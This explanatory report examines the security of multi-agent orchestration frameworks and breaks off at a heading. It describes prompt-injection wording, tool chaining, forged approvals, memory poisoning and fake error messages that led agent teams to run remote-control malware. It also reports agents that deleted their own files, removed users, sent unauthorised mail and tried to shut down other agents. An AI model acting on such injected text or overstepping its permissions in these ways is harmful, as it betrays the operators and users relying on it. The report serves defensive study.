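# Safety and governance risks of multi-agent orchestration frameworks for language models

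## What is an orchestration framework, and what does it control?

An orchestration framework is a software library that connects language-model agents, the tools they use and the data they store, and controls what runs next. Developers use these frameworks to build teams of agents that divide up a job. Well-known examples are LangChain and LangGraph (from the company LangChain), AutoGen and its successor Microsoft Agent Framework (from Microsoft), and CrewAI (from the company of the same name). A key use is automating business processes. For example, Microsoft's handout *WEF 2025 Leave Behind AutoGen* (2025) describes teams in which one agent does research, another produces a document and a third reviews it.

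Some of these agents can send mail, alter records or make payments. Their safety then depends on the quality of the model and also on who passes work to whom, which functions each agent can call, what the system saves, and where a person can step in.

### How one agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or refund a ticket by itself. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until the task ends. A tool is a function that the agent can call to act outside the model, for example to read a file, send mail or run code.

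*LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones* (Runkle, 2025) describes the loop. The developer picks a model and gives it a prompt and some tools. The program sends a request to the model. If the model replies with a final answer, the loop ends. If it replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its input values, the program runs that function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

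In a demonstration from Microsoft's guide to AutoGen, a customer asks for a refund. The refund agent asks for the flight number, receives 507811, and writes a call to a function named `refund_flight` with that number. The program runs the function, which returns "Flight 507811 refunded". The function would return the same message for any flight number, and the prompt tells the agent that it needs only the number. That is acceptable in a tutorial, but a real airline would need authorization, which means deciding whether a given requester may perform a given operation on a given resource. The basic loop doesn't include this step, so it runs the call the model wrote unless a developer has added a check.

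### What the framework adds

A competent programmer can write that loop in a page of code. A framework becomes worth using when a job involves several agents, must survive a crash, or has to wait two days for a signature.

An orchestration framework's control starts with tool registration, in which the developer lists each agent's functions and the framework describes them to the model and runs them on request. Routing then determines which agent or function gets the next turn. The orchestrator, which can be a model or fixed code, assigns work to the other agents. A handoff transfers a task or control from one agent to another. In AutoGen, a handoff is a tool call. In the refund demonstration, for example, the travel agent calls a function named `transfer_to_flights_refunder`, and the refund agent gets the next turn. Some models can write several tool calls at once, which may cause several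 handoffs to happen together, so Microsoft advises developers to switch parallel calls off.

Shared state is data that several agents in a workflow read and write. In the simplest case, it is one message history that all the agents see. A checkpoint is a saved copy of that state from which the workflow can resume. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves one after each step, so a workflow with two agents in a row leaves four: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each agent. After a failure, the workflow restarts from the last successful step. A developer can also replay the workflow from an older checkpoint, but this runs the later steps again, including any requests to outside services, so a step that paid a bill can pay it again.

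A LangGraph checkpoint also separates data from metadata, a distinction that matters a good deal for safety. One field holds the data, which is what the agents have produced. Other fields hold the name of the next step, any error from a task, and a record of how the run got there. These status reports and error messages are metadata, which steers what happens next. For example, "Invoice for 1,480 euros" is data, while "attachment unreadable, try the converter" is metadata. Ordinary code that reads the next step from its own field will not mistake one for the other.

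A model acting as orchestrator has no such protection, because both kinds of text reach it in the same conversation. Even fixed rules can fail to separate the two. The refund team in AutoGen stops when a message contains the word TERMINATE, so an agent that happened to quote that word from a customer's letter would also stop the team.

### Three ways to connect a team

A team's topology is the pattern of which agents may pass messages or work to which others. Most designs use one of three patterns or a mixture of them.

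When the order of steps is fixed, the developer specifies it in advance. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a copywriter agent that drafts a slogan, followed by a reviewer agent that comments on it. A message can change what each agent writes, but not which agent runs next. Steps don't have to be agents. In LangGraph, a step may be an ordinary function or a single model call.

A central orchestrator assigns the work and collects the results. LangChain's *Multi-agent* describes a version called subagents, in which the main agent treats every other agent as a tool and each subagent starts without the earlier conversation. This isolation limits what each subagent sees, and it also makes the system depend heavily on the main agent's judgment.

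Peer-to-peer teams have no central coordinator. Each agent decides when to hand over a task and to whom. In Swarm, AutoGen's version, all agents share the same message history. Developers can still limit handovers. For example, in Microsoft Agent Framework's handoff pattern, the developer declares which agents may hand over to which, and the agents choose only among those routes (Microsoft, May 7, 2026).

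Whether a central agent or handoffs between agents require fewer model calls depends on the task. In LangChain's worked examples, a simple purchase takes four calls with a central agent and three with handoffs, because results don't have to return through the center. Comparing three programming languages takes five calls and about 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with a central agent, but seven or more calls and at least 14,000 tokens with handoffs, which must run one after another. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they suggest why developers choose a topology for speed and price before anyone has asked about safety.

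The frameworks differ mainly in which of these patterns they make easy. LangChain provides a ready-made single-agent loop. It is built on LangGraph, which lets a developer define any graph of steps, some in fixed code and some left to a model. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* presents this mixture as one of LangGraph's core strengths. AutoGen treats a team as a group chat, and its variants differ in how the next speaker is chosen: by a central selector, by the agent that spoke last, or by a predefined graph. CrewAI offers a sequential process and a hierarchical one. According to CrewAI's *Processes*, the manager in the hierarchical process allocates the tasks, reviews the outputs and judges whether each task is complete, so the same agent plans the work and evaluates it.

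A job may not need several agents, and the vendors themselves are cautious about using them. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with one agent, because splitting the work too early creates more prompts, more records to read and more points where someone must approve something. Microsoft's documentation recommends writing a plain function instead of using even one agent if the function can do the task.

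### History and present status

Harrison Chase released LangChain as an open-source project in October 2022. LangGraph followed in January 2024, and both reached version 1.0 in October 2025. Since then, LangChain's standard agent has run on top of LangGraph, so a flaw in LangGraph can affect people who chose only LangChain. Both are under active development. LangChain's version 1.4.6 dates from October 14, 2026, and LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026) lists that version under November 20, the fifth release of the month. CrewAI is also current, with online documentation for version 1.15.11. Its framework was built independently of LangChain, so it inherits neither LangChain's bugs nor its fixes.

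Microsoft released AutoGen in October 2023 as a research project, alongside Semantic Kernel, its more conservative library for connecting models to business software. In October 2025 it announced that the two would merge into Microsoft Agent Framework. A maintainer wrote in Microsoft's *AutoGen Update* that AutoGen would keep receiving critical bug fixes and security patches but no significant new features, and the company told VentureBeat that the same applied to Semantic Kernel. Agent Framework became a release candidate in February 2026. Version 1.0 came out on April 3, with the topologies developed in AutoGen and support for checkpoints and human approval.

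A later repository page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, describes the project as "community managed going forward", and its notice no longer mentions security patches. This does not strictly contradict the earlier statement, since volunteers can also patch software, but a company that runs AutoGen in December 2026 should not assume that Microsoft will fix the next vulnerability. Much of the research tested AutoGen, and its findings about group chats between models may well apply to the successor, but findings about AutoGen's code may not.

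### A team that pays invoices

Consider a company that has four agents process the invoices its suppliers send by mail. An orchestrator, here a model, assigns the work.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Reports from the other three | Assign the next task |
| Mail reader | Supplier mail and attachments | Search the mailbox, extract supplier, amount and bank account |
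| Bookkeeper | The extract and the ledger | Write to the ledger, make payments |
| Reviewer | The extract and the ledger entry | Approve or reject |

When the system works as intended, the mail reader extracts the figures, the bookkeeper enters them, the reviewer checks the entry against the extracted figures, and the orchestrator tells the bookkeeper to pay. The bookkeeper has access to the payment tool from the start, so unless a developer has written the order of steps into code, only the orchestrator's instructions put the review before the payment.

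The team has several trust boundaries, points where data or requests pass between components with different privileges or reliability. One is between the suppliers and the mail reader. Anyone who knows the address can send that agent a prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions, either typed in directly or hidden in content the model reads. The boundary between the mail reader and the bookkeeper is easier to overlook because the message comes from inside the team, but the extract is no more reliable than the mail it came from. There are also boundaries at the ledger and the bank, where a line of text results in a record or a payment. The saved state needs protection too, because anyone who can edit a checkpoint can change what the team treats as already done.

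The reviewer is a weaker boundary because it is another model and compares the ledger with the mail reader's extract, not the original invoice. If the extract is wrong, the ledger will still match it. A stricter company would add an approval step, which pauses the workflow until a person accepts, edits or rejects an action. If the bookkeeper also wrote and ran its own code to reconcile accounts, the company would want a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

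Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that the bounded trust boundaries most security frameworks assume do not hold for such teams at all, because agents share memory and pass on authority through chains of delegation. This seems right for text, since a sentence from a supplier's mail can end up in any of the four agents' conversations. It seems too strong for tools and credentials, because the company can still withhold the bank password from the mail reader. Being able to do this is probably the best safety argument for splitting the job among several agents.

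### Where a fault can lie

When a team of agents goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model, in the framework's code, in the application (the prompts, tool lists and routing that the company's developers wrote) or in the deployment (the credentials, settings, network and software versions it runs with). Faults in any of these can look the same from outside, for example when the company pays the same invoice twice.

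The model behind the bookkeeper may have written the payment call twice, an error that a better model or a clearer prompt would make rarer. The fault could also be in the library, LangGraph. When one of several parallel steps fails, LangGraph should keep the results of the steps that succeeded and not run them again. A bug that lost those results would repeat the payment, and the maintainers would have to fix it for all users.

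A third possibility is that the fault lies in the application. After a pause for human approval, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, as LangChain documents. If the developer put the payment before the pause in the same step, the system pays twice even though the library works as described. The fault could also lie in the deployment, if the people who run the system chose to save state only when a run ends. If the machine crashes after the payment, no record of the new run survives, and when a clerk starts the invoice over, the system pays it again.

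To tell these apart, an investigator needs the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. It shows whether the model made two payment calls or the program executed a single call twice.

Vendors assign much of the responsibility in advance. Microsoft's documentation makes the developer responsible for testing the application, for adding safeguards such as content filters, and, where outside systems are involved, for ensuring suitable permissions, boundaries and approvals. Because this is a supplier's notice about its own product, it does little to settle who should answer for a bug in the library. The easiest fix doesn't settle it either. A payment function that checked the bank's records and refused to pay the same invoice number twice would have prevented all four double payments, but the developer would have caused only one of them.

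## How do frameworks decide which agent may use which tool?

By default, the developer decides which tools an agent may use when listing the tools for each agent. When a model calls a tool, the framework checks only that the tool is on that agent's list and that the inputs have the right format. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) traced the public code of LangChain and LangGraph from a model's reply to the function call. The program looks up the tool's name, usually validates the format of the inputs, and runs the function without checking the input values against a policy. Mellafe Zuvic found the same gap in LlamaIndex, another agent framework, and in the toolkit that the payment company Stripe publishes for agents.

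In the invoice team, these checks keep the mail reader from paying anyone, because its list has no payment tool. They also reject a payment if the amount is a word like "soon" instead of a number. But they don't control when an agent may use a tool it has been given, so a payment to a stranger's account goes through if the account number is well formed.

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain's standard code a scripted model reply with a tool call to move a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account, and the code executed the call against a mock backend. A scripted reply is fair because the test is about how the code handles a bad call, not how often models write one. Developers can add an approval step that would catch the call, but the default code doesn't include one.

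### Identity, authorization and trust propagation

To decide whether to allow a tool call, a system has to know who is asking and on whose behalf. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separates three easily confused concerns. Identity establishes who is requesting an action and whether anyone has verified that claim. Authorization determines what that requester may do, and is the step the refund demonstration lacked. Trust propagation concerns whether a request's original authority and source remain distinguishable as it passes between components.

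Frameworks identify agents by labels. LangChain uses roles that the application defines, LangGraph uses node names and thread numbers, and AutoGen uses agent IDs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with persistent workspaces, uses agent and session IDs. These labels route messages but don't verify who is making a request, because any sender can write any name and a session ID stays the same no matter who is sending messages in that session.

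*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case on the chat platform Discord in which a user changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and asked the agent for privileged operations. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent compared the permanent user ID and refused. In a new private channel, it had no history to go by, so it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. The permanent ID would have exposed the impostor in either channel, but the application left the comparison to the model. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the IDs before any message reached the model.

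Verifying an agent's identity does not establish what it is authorized to do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. For example, even if the bookkeeper could verify that a message came from the mail reader, the mail reader would still have no authority over payments.

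Failures of trust propagation are harder to notice. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) attributes the risk to implicit trust, where agents accept instructions or summaries from other agents without verifying their authority. For example, the mail reader's extract may not show the bookkeeper that a supplier wrote the sentence about a new bank account.

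### The confused deputy

Suppose a supplier's email asks the company to pay an open invoice to a new bank account at once. Neither the supplier nor the mail-reading agent has the right to move the company's money. But the mail-reading agent copies the new account into its extract, the orchestrator passes the job on, and the bookkeeping agent pays. Nobody has stolen a password, and the payment is logged as an agent using a tool from its own list.

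The bookkeeper is a confused deputy, a component that uses its own privileges to carry out a request from someone who lacks them. The term comes from a 1988 article by Hardy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition formally as a user lacking permission to access a resource that the agent is permitted to access. In its example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which can open the database for administrative work, answers. The employee is a logged-in user, whereas the request in the invoice case comes from the author of a document, who is not a user of the system. Surapani and colleagues count both as the same failure and describe prompt injection as untrusted content being carried out with a human's authority.

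*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can get around limits on its tools by asking another agent to act. The researchers used a version of AutoGen in which every agent receives every message. One agent controlled a household's smart lock. They added a web-search agent from an outside source, with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it broadcast the request and the lock agent opened the door. The attack also worked on standard AutoGen and on a system with peer-to-peer messages, so limiting the broadcast would not have been enough to prevent it. Hostile text in a web page could also make a search agent without hidden instructions send the same request.

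A better-trained model may refuse more often, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The paper also describes a variant, possible where agents can create other agents, in which an agent without a permission launches one that has it.

### Whose rights should count?

In all these cases, the delegated request ran with the rights of the agent that executed it. The safe rule is narrower:

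allowed rights = requester's rights ∩ executing agent's rights ∩ what the task needs

The symbol ∩ means that an operation must appear in all three sets. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice team to pay invoice 2207, a 1,480-euro bill from a paper supplier whose account is on file.

| Operation | Clerk | Bookkeeper agent | This task | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
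| Pay the supplier's account on file | Up to €5,000 | Up to €50,000 | €1,480, once | €1,480, once |
| Pay the supplier's other open invoices | Up to €5,000 | Up to €50,000 | No | No |
| Pay an account not on file | No | Up to €50,000 | No | No |
| Change a supplier's account on file | No | Yes | No | No |
| Approve a travel claim | Yes | No | No | No |

If a system checks only the executing agent's permissions, a persuasive email can get the bookkeeper to do anything listed in its column. Under the rule, the fraudulent request fails because the clerk is not allowed to pay an unknown account. The system must also check the task, because both the clerk and the bookkeeper may pay the other open invoices, and only the task rules them out.

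The rule depends on identifying the requester correctly. If the system treats the mail reader as the requester, the intersection contains no payments, so the company can't pay anyone. If it treats the clerk as the requester, the mail could still do harm by supplying the figures that define the task. Surapani and colleagues resolve this by keeping two graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, here from the clerk through the orchestrator to the bookkeeper. The other records where information came from, here from the supplier through the mail reader. The mail may supply an invoice number but not permission, and the limits on the amount and the account must come from something the supplier cannot edit, such as the purchase order.

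The third set, what the task needs, is the hardest to write down. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, and they acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. A request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal, but a program would need the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time limit to enforce it. Surapani and colleagues regard the problem of deriving these limits from the goal as unsolved. It is manageable for invoices, because a purchase order already contains most of the limits. For an open-ended research assignment, the third set may be little more than a guess, and protection then depends on the other two sets.

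Two recent designs show how much of the rule ordinary code can enforce. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own control, checks each call against a policy written by the operator. It refuses tools that the policy doesn't cover, values that are not on an approved list, amounts above a ceiling, and calls that lack a required one-time key, which protects against repeated payments. It also refuses a call if any error occurs. In tests, it blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, as well as 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. The tests also exposed a mistake in an early prototype, which accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". The design works only if no part of the policy comes from a model's output, because otherwise the text that corrupts a call could corrupt the policy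 too.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a defense that controls how information flows between tools and agents. It labels each tool and agent by sensitivity and reliability, records what information passes between them, and blocks suspicious paths, such as unfiltered web content leading to a high-impact action. No attack in their benchmarks succeeded, but the policies were written with those classes of attack in mind, and SEAgent permits any action that matches no policy. For payments, refusing by default, as ScopeGate does, seems better.

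### Twelve experiments on four frameworks

Lazer and colleagues ran the broadest direct test of these boundaries. They built equivalent systems in LangChain 1.2.17, LangGraph 1.1.10, AutoGen 0.7.5 and OpenClaw 2026.6.11, all using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In each of twelve experiments, they paired a harmless task with an attack and recorded what the system did, so proposing a forbidden command without running it did not count as a breach. The table merges the two prompt injection experiments, one direct and one through a document, because their results were identical.

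| Attack | LangChain | LangGraph | AutoGen | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get an agent to call a file tool its task doesn't need | Called it | Called it | Did not | Called it |
| Chain permitted tools to reach a secret file | Read it | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Exploit an outdated file check | Read it | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Follow a path out of the assigned folder | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
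| Inject operating-system commands | Adopted, then stopped | Resisted | Resisted | Resisted |
| Pass an encoded instruction to a privileged agent | Partial success | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Delegate a hostile command | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Forge a delegation, no check in place | Disclosed secret | Disclosed secret | Disclosed secret | Disclosed secret |
| Forge a reviewer's approval, no check in place | Acted on it | Acted on it | Acted on it | Acted on it |
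| Plant false claims in the session | 78.0% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 66.9% |
| Plant false claims in stored memory | 47.6% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 45.1% |

The injection tests used four styles of wording. Three failed on all four systems: crude orders to ignore earlier instructions, messages that posed as a new task, and messages that claimed a developer's authority. The fourth, which presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, worked on three systems. None of them printed the secret in its answer, but the tool had already read the file, and a tool that makes payments or deletes data would already have done its damage. In the chaining test, the agents had permission only to summarize a report, but they also had tools for reading, encoding and writing files. In all four systems, the agents used these tools to open the secret file.

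The outdated file check is a different kind of fault. The program verified that a link pointed to a permitted file, someone then redirected the link, and the program later followed it to a private file. LangChain and LangGraph had kept the result of the check in stored state, and in AutoGen one agent had passed it to another. Replacing the model would not help, because it had little to do with the fault; the application has to check where the link points when it reads the file.

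Two experiments tested whether a team of agents is safer when the agent that reads untrusted material has no dangerous tools. In one, a component that could only decode text passed its output to another that could create files. The second component followed the decoded instruction in every system, although LangChain's run garbled the file name. In the other, a planner without access to the command line wrote instructions for an executor that had it. A vague request for remote maintenance led to an ordinary connection command, which ran in a simulated shell. An openly hostile request also reached the executor, and only a filter on the shell stopped it. Splitting a job among agents limits what each can do directly, but it offers little protection if one agent acts on whatever another sends.

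### What the protected versions added

Lazer and colleagues built the systems for forged delegation and forged identity twice, once without a check and once with one. In the unprotected version, an agent took an instruction and its claim of administrative authority from a project summary and passed both to an agent that could read files. The protected version checked before the handoff whether the originating agent had the right to delegate such a request. If it didn't, the program deleted the requested action and file path, and either withheld the file tool from the next agent or gave the job to an agent without that tool. None of the four systems revealed the secret.

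The forged approval was a message stating that a trusted reviewer had agreed, and without a check, the executor accepted it. In the protected version, a reviewer issued a structured record with the approved action, the file name and a request number, and a coordinator compared these fields with the request before anything ran. This stopped the forgeries, and genuine requests still went through.

Elsewhere in the suite, LangChain's approval step stopped the injected commands after the agent had adopted them. Checks on the resolved file path kept three systems inside their folder, and a sandbox did the same for OpenClaw. The paper reports no protected version for tool chaining, the outdated file check, the encoded instruction or the memory attacks.

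The researchers added many of these protections themselves, writing middleware for LangChain, fixed routes for LangGraph and supervising agents for AutoGen, and configuring OpenClaw's runtime restrictions. The results therefore describe particular applications, and Lazer and colleagues rightly decline to rank the frameworks. The same caution applies to the exceptions. AutoGen's refusal to call the secret-file tool might reflect its design, or only how the prompts happened to reach the model.

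### False memories

Memory poisoning plants false information in an agent's memory to influence its later answers. It can work without anyone exceeding a permission. In the session experiment, the researchers inserted false claims about twelve areas of operations into the conversation, phrased as recaps, handoff notes, emergency notices or reports on past incidents. The systems repeated the false claim in 66.9% to 92.8% of answers, and none produced it in control runs where it had not been planted. Over three successive questions, the rates stayed between 60.4% and 95.8%.

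Having the model check its answer did not reliably help. LangGraph's version drafted an answer and then verified it, and AutoGen's had a critic, yet both repeated more falsehoods than LangChain's single pass, probably because the verifier checked against the same poisoned conversation. OpenClaw repeated falsehoods least often, but it also answered only 61.3% of questions correctly when nothing was poisoned, compared with 87.5% to 90.7% for the others. It may therefore have repeated fewer falsehoods partly because it was worse at using its memory.

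The experiment with stored memory is harder to interpret. The systems searched a shared store of 84 true and 72 false records, retrieved a false one for 82.3% of the poisoned questions, and repeated its claim in 45.1% to 49.3% of answers. But they answered only 24.1% to 33.3% of the clean questions correctly, so the experiment is a poor measure of the effect of false records. The small differences between the frameworks probably mean nothing.

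*Agents of Chaos* reports a case outside a benchmark in which such an influence persisted. An outsider persuaded an agent to co-write rules for a chat server and keep a link to the document in its memory file. The outsider could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays with instructions for each. The agent removed users from the server, sent unauthorized mail, tried to shut down other agents and passed the document on to them. For the invoice team, the equivalent would be a false entry in memory about a supplier's account. A payment check that relied on the team's memory would approve the wrong account, but a check against the company's own supplier records would not.

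### How far the results reach

The main limit of Lazer and colleagues' results is the model they tested, gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 as a small, cheap model. In tests of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports, gpt-4o-mini attempted the unauthorized call every time when the attack was disguised as part of the job. The twelve low-cost models averaged 60.3% and the fifteen flagship models 18.9%, and one flagship, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, never attempted the call. A company with a current flagship model should expect fewer successful attacks than Lazer and colleagues saw where success depended on persuading the model, but no improvement on the outdated file check. Many companies also run cheaper models for high-volume work such as reading mail, so the older results are still relevant to them. Except in the two memory experiments, Lazer and colleagues give a verdict for each system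 but no rate, so it is impossible to say how often an attack would work.

Code audits don't depend on how a model behaves, and their findings agree. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) checked LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen for eight protections, including permissions that can only narrow at each handoff, short-lived credentials, revocation and authorization decisions made outside the model. None of the frameworks provided any of the eight by default, though Dantuluri and Sundi note that none claims to be an authorization system. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills this gap, so they have an interest in finding one. But Mellafe Zuvic independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

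### Credentials: shared keys and per-user tokens

A bank or a mail server has no access to the framework's tool lists. It accepts or rejects each call based on the credential sent with it, so the type of credential determines which parts of the safe rule it can enforce.

The simplest type is a static key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it. Surapani and colleagues note that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one, or a legitimate call from an injected one. If the bookkeeper pays with a single company-wide key, the bank does not take the clerk's limit of 5,000 euros into account.

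The main alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant a program a token with limited scope and lifetime. The token ties each call to a person, so the access decision can take that person's rights into account. It does much less to restrict the agent to its task, because a scope such as `email.send` permits sending mail without specifying to whom or for what purpose.

LangChain supports both types for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. For deployed systems, LangChain recommends that each run access the server as the user who started it, not through a shared credential. The developer authenticates that user, then obtains a token for them from a login system that the company has to supply. When a run needs access that the user has not yet granted,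 LangChain's hosted platform can pause the run and show the user a link to grant it. By default, LangChain limits the resulting token to the agent that requested it. The documentation also advises against storing secrets in a graph's state, because LangGraph saves that state in a checkpoint after each step and a password placed there would be saved in successive checkpoints.

Many MCP servers do not check who is using their tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which about 41% offered their tools without any authentication, 29% used static keys, and 30% used OAuth. The 41% figure sounds worse than it is, because most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. However, one of the others gave anyone who connected access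 to more than 5,000 customer records. All 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could test in full had at least one flaw in how they used OAuth, and many of the 325 flaws found could expose data or let an attacker take over an account. This rate may not hold for servers inside companies, because the researchers could fully test only servers that were reachable from outside and let new clients register automatically.

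The July 2026 revision of MCP requires clients to check which authorization server a response came from when the response names one, and forbids them to reuse one server's credentials with another. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes these rules as clarifications of established practice rather than new concepts. They help with the link between a client and a server, but do not narrow rights when one agent hands work to another.

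### Narrowing rights at each handoff

OAuth's token exchange extension lets a service trade a user's token for one that an agent can use on the user's behalf. The new token can list every party in the chain of delegation, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that recording the chain is different from narrowing the rights passed along it. The bank could learn that a payment request passed from the clerk through the orchestrator to the bookkeeper, while the bookkeeper still held every right the clerk had granted at the start.

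Much of the work of 2026 therefore builds on tokens that a holder can restrict but never widen. The orchestrator would receive a token for paying registered suppliers up to 5,000 euros, and give the bookkeeper a copy restricted to invoice 2207, 1,480 euros and the next ten minutes. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each delegating agent signs the narrower token. Before a call runs, the system traces the chain back to the original grant and checks at every step that the signature is valid, the rights have only shrunk and nobody has revoked them. It doesn't rely on an earlier result, so it avoids the mistake behind the outdated file check. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full from partial delegation and adds a conditional kind, in which an agent may act only under stated circumstances, for example on data from the EU.

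Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker on this principle, a program through which every tool call must pass. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent with an ordinary shared token could reach all 8,100 possible actions. With a narrowed token it could reach 1.5 on average, exactly those in its assigned task. This result follows from the design more than it tests it, because the simulation specified each task precisely and used no live model. The timing is more informative. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to reply, so speed is not a reason to omit it. Most of the effort is in running the broker and defining the tasks.

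An agent with a narrow token can still misuse the permissions it has. For example, an agent allowed to read salaries and send mail could leak salaries by mail. Existing delegation standards lack limits on such combinations, according to *Bounded Agents*. *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties delegated rights to a purpose and adds rules on where information may flow, which block a leak even if each step is permitted on its own. Permissions can also change during a long task. If the clerk's right to make payments is revoked at noon, an agent that checked it at nine must not go on paying. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a revocation has to interrupt agents in the middle of their work. It also warns of agents that keep running after someone has shut down their supervisor.

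When the agents belong to different companies, there may be no one to issue the tokens. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such agents often have no common authority to verify them to one another. If the paper supplier also used an agent, the company's mail reader would need a way to tell it from an impostor. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft set of requirements for a standard, says that existing tokens were made for a single organization and a few steps of delegation.

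Standards bodies are at an early stage. A March draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) would have services use the identity of the user behind an agent in each authorization decision and record it in the audit trail. A working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that narrows permissions at each handoff, binds them to a particular agent, makes them short-lived and enforces them outside the model. A company that wants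 all four for its invoice team therefore has to assemble them itself or buy them.

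## What happens when one agent reads hostile content?

Narrow permissions limit what each agent can do, but they don't determine which agent acts next. In many teams, an orchestrator model selects the next agent based on the other agents' reports. If one of those agents has just read a hostile file or web page, its report can carry the attacker's text to the orchestrator and redirect the whole team.

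Suppose an attachment in the invoice team's mailbox contains a fake error message instead of an invoice. The message says that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The mail reader reports that it could not read the attachment and passes on the advice. The orchestrator sees only the mail reader's report, not the hostile file, so it sees a failed step with a suggested fix. If the company has also given the team an agent that runs code, the orchestrator may tell that agent to run the file, which starts the attacker's program.

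This is control-flow hijacking, an attack in which hostile content changes which agent or tool the system runs next. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, it can succeed even when the agent that reads the content behaves correctly, because the mail reader only has to report a false error accurately. The attacker's text enters the system as data, but it reaches the orchestrator as metadata, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to run next. The mail reader becomes a confused deputy, because the attacker's request now carries the mail reader's authority.

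The attack depends on a model's ability to work around errors, which also makes it useful as an orchestrator. When fixed code can't read a file, it stops or tries again. A model can read the error, find another way to open the file and assign a different agent to try it, which is usually what the user wants. Genuine error messages often include the fix, such as a program to install, so a rule to ignore all advice in error messages would disrupt many ordinary tasks.

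### The first systematic test

In March 2025, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this attack in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, whose Data Interpreter writes and runs code in a notebook. They used three AutoGen orchestrators: Magentic-One, a model that keeps a ledger of tasks; Selector, a model without a ledger; and Round Robin, which gives the agents turns in a preset order.

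In the main experiment, a user asked the team to look at a web page. The page was meant to get the team to download and open a file, which would then lead it to run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers combined three styles of false error message with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times, for about 60 runs for each system and model. The table shows how often the team ran the program.

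| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% across the five systems. Its figures for individual models average 67% to 77%, so it seems to have swapped its AutoGen averages with those for a similar attack through a local file. The web attack therefore probably succeeded more often than the reported averages suggest.

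Three older prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the systems where the researchers tested them. When asked directly for the same malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Yet multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. GPT-4o's training to refuse such requests from users evidently did not carry over to error reports from other agents.

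Text filters would have missed some variants of the attack. A screenshot of the hostile page, which had no text for a filter to scan, worked in 27% to 36% of runs on AutoGen. The researchers also read the message aloud in a video, and a team of agents that transcribed the audio occasionally ran the malicious program.

### When one agent refuses

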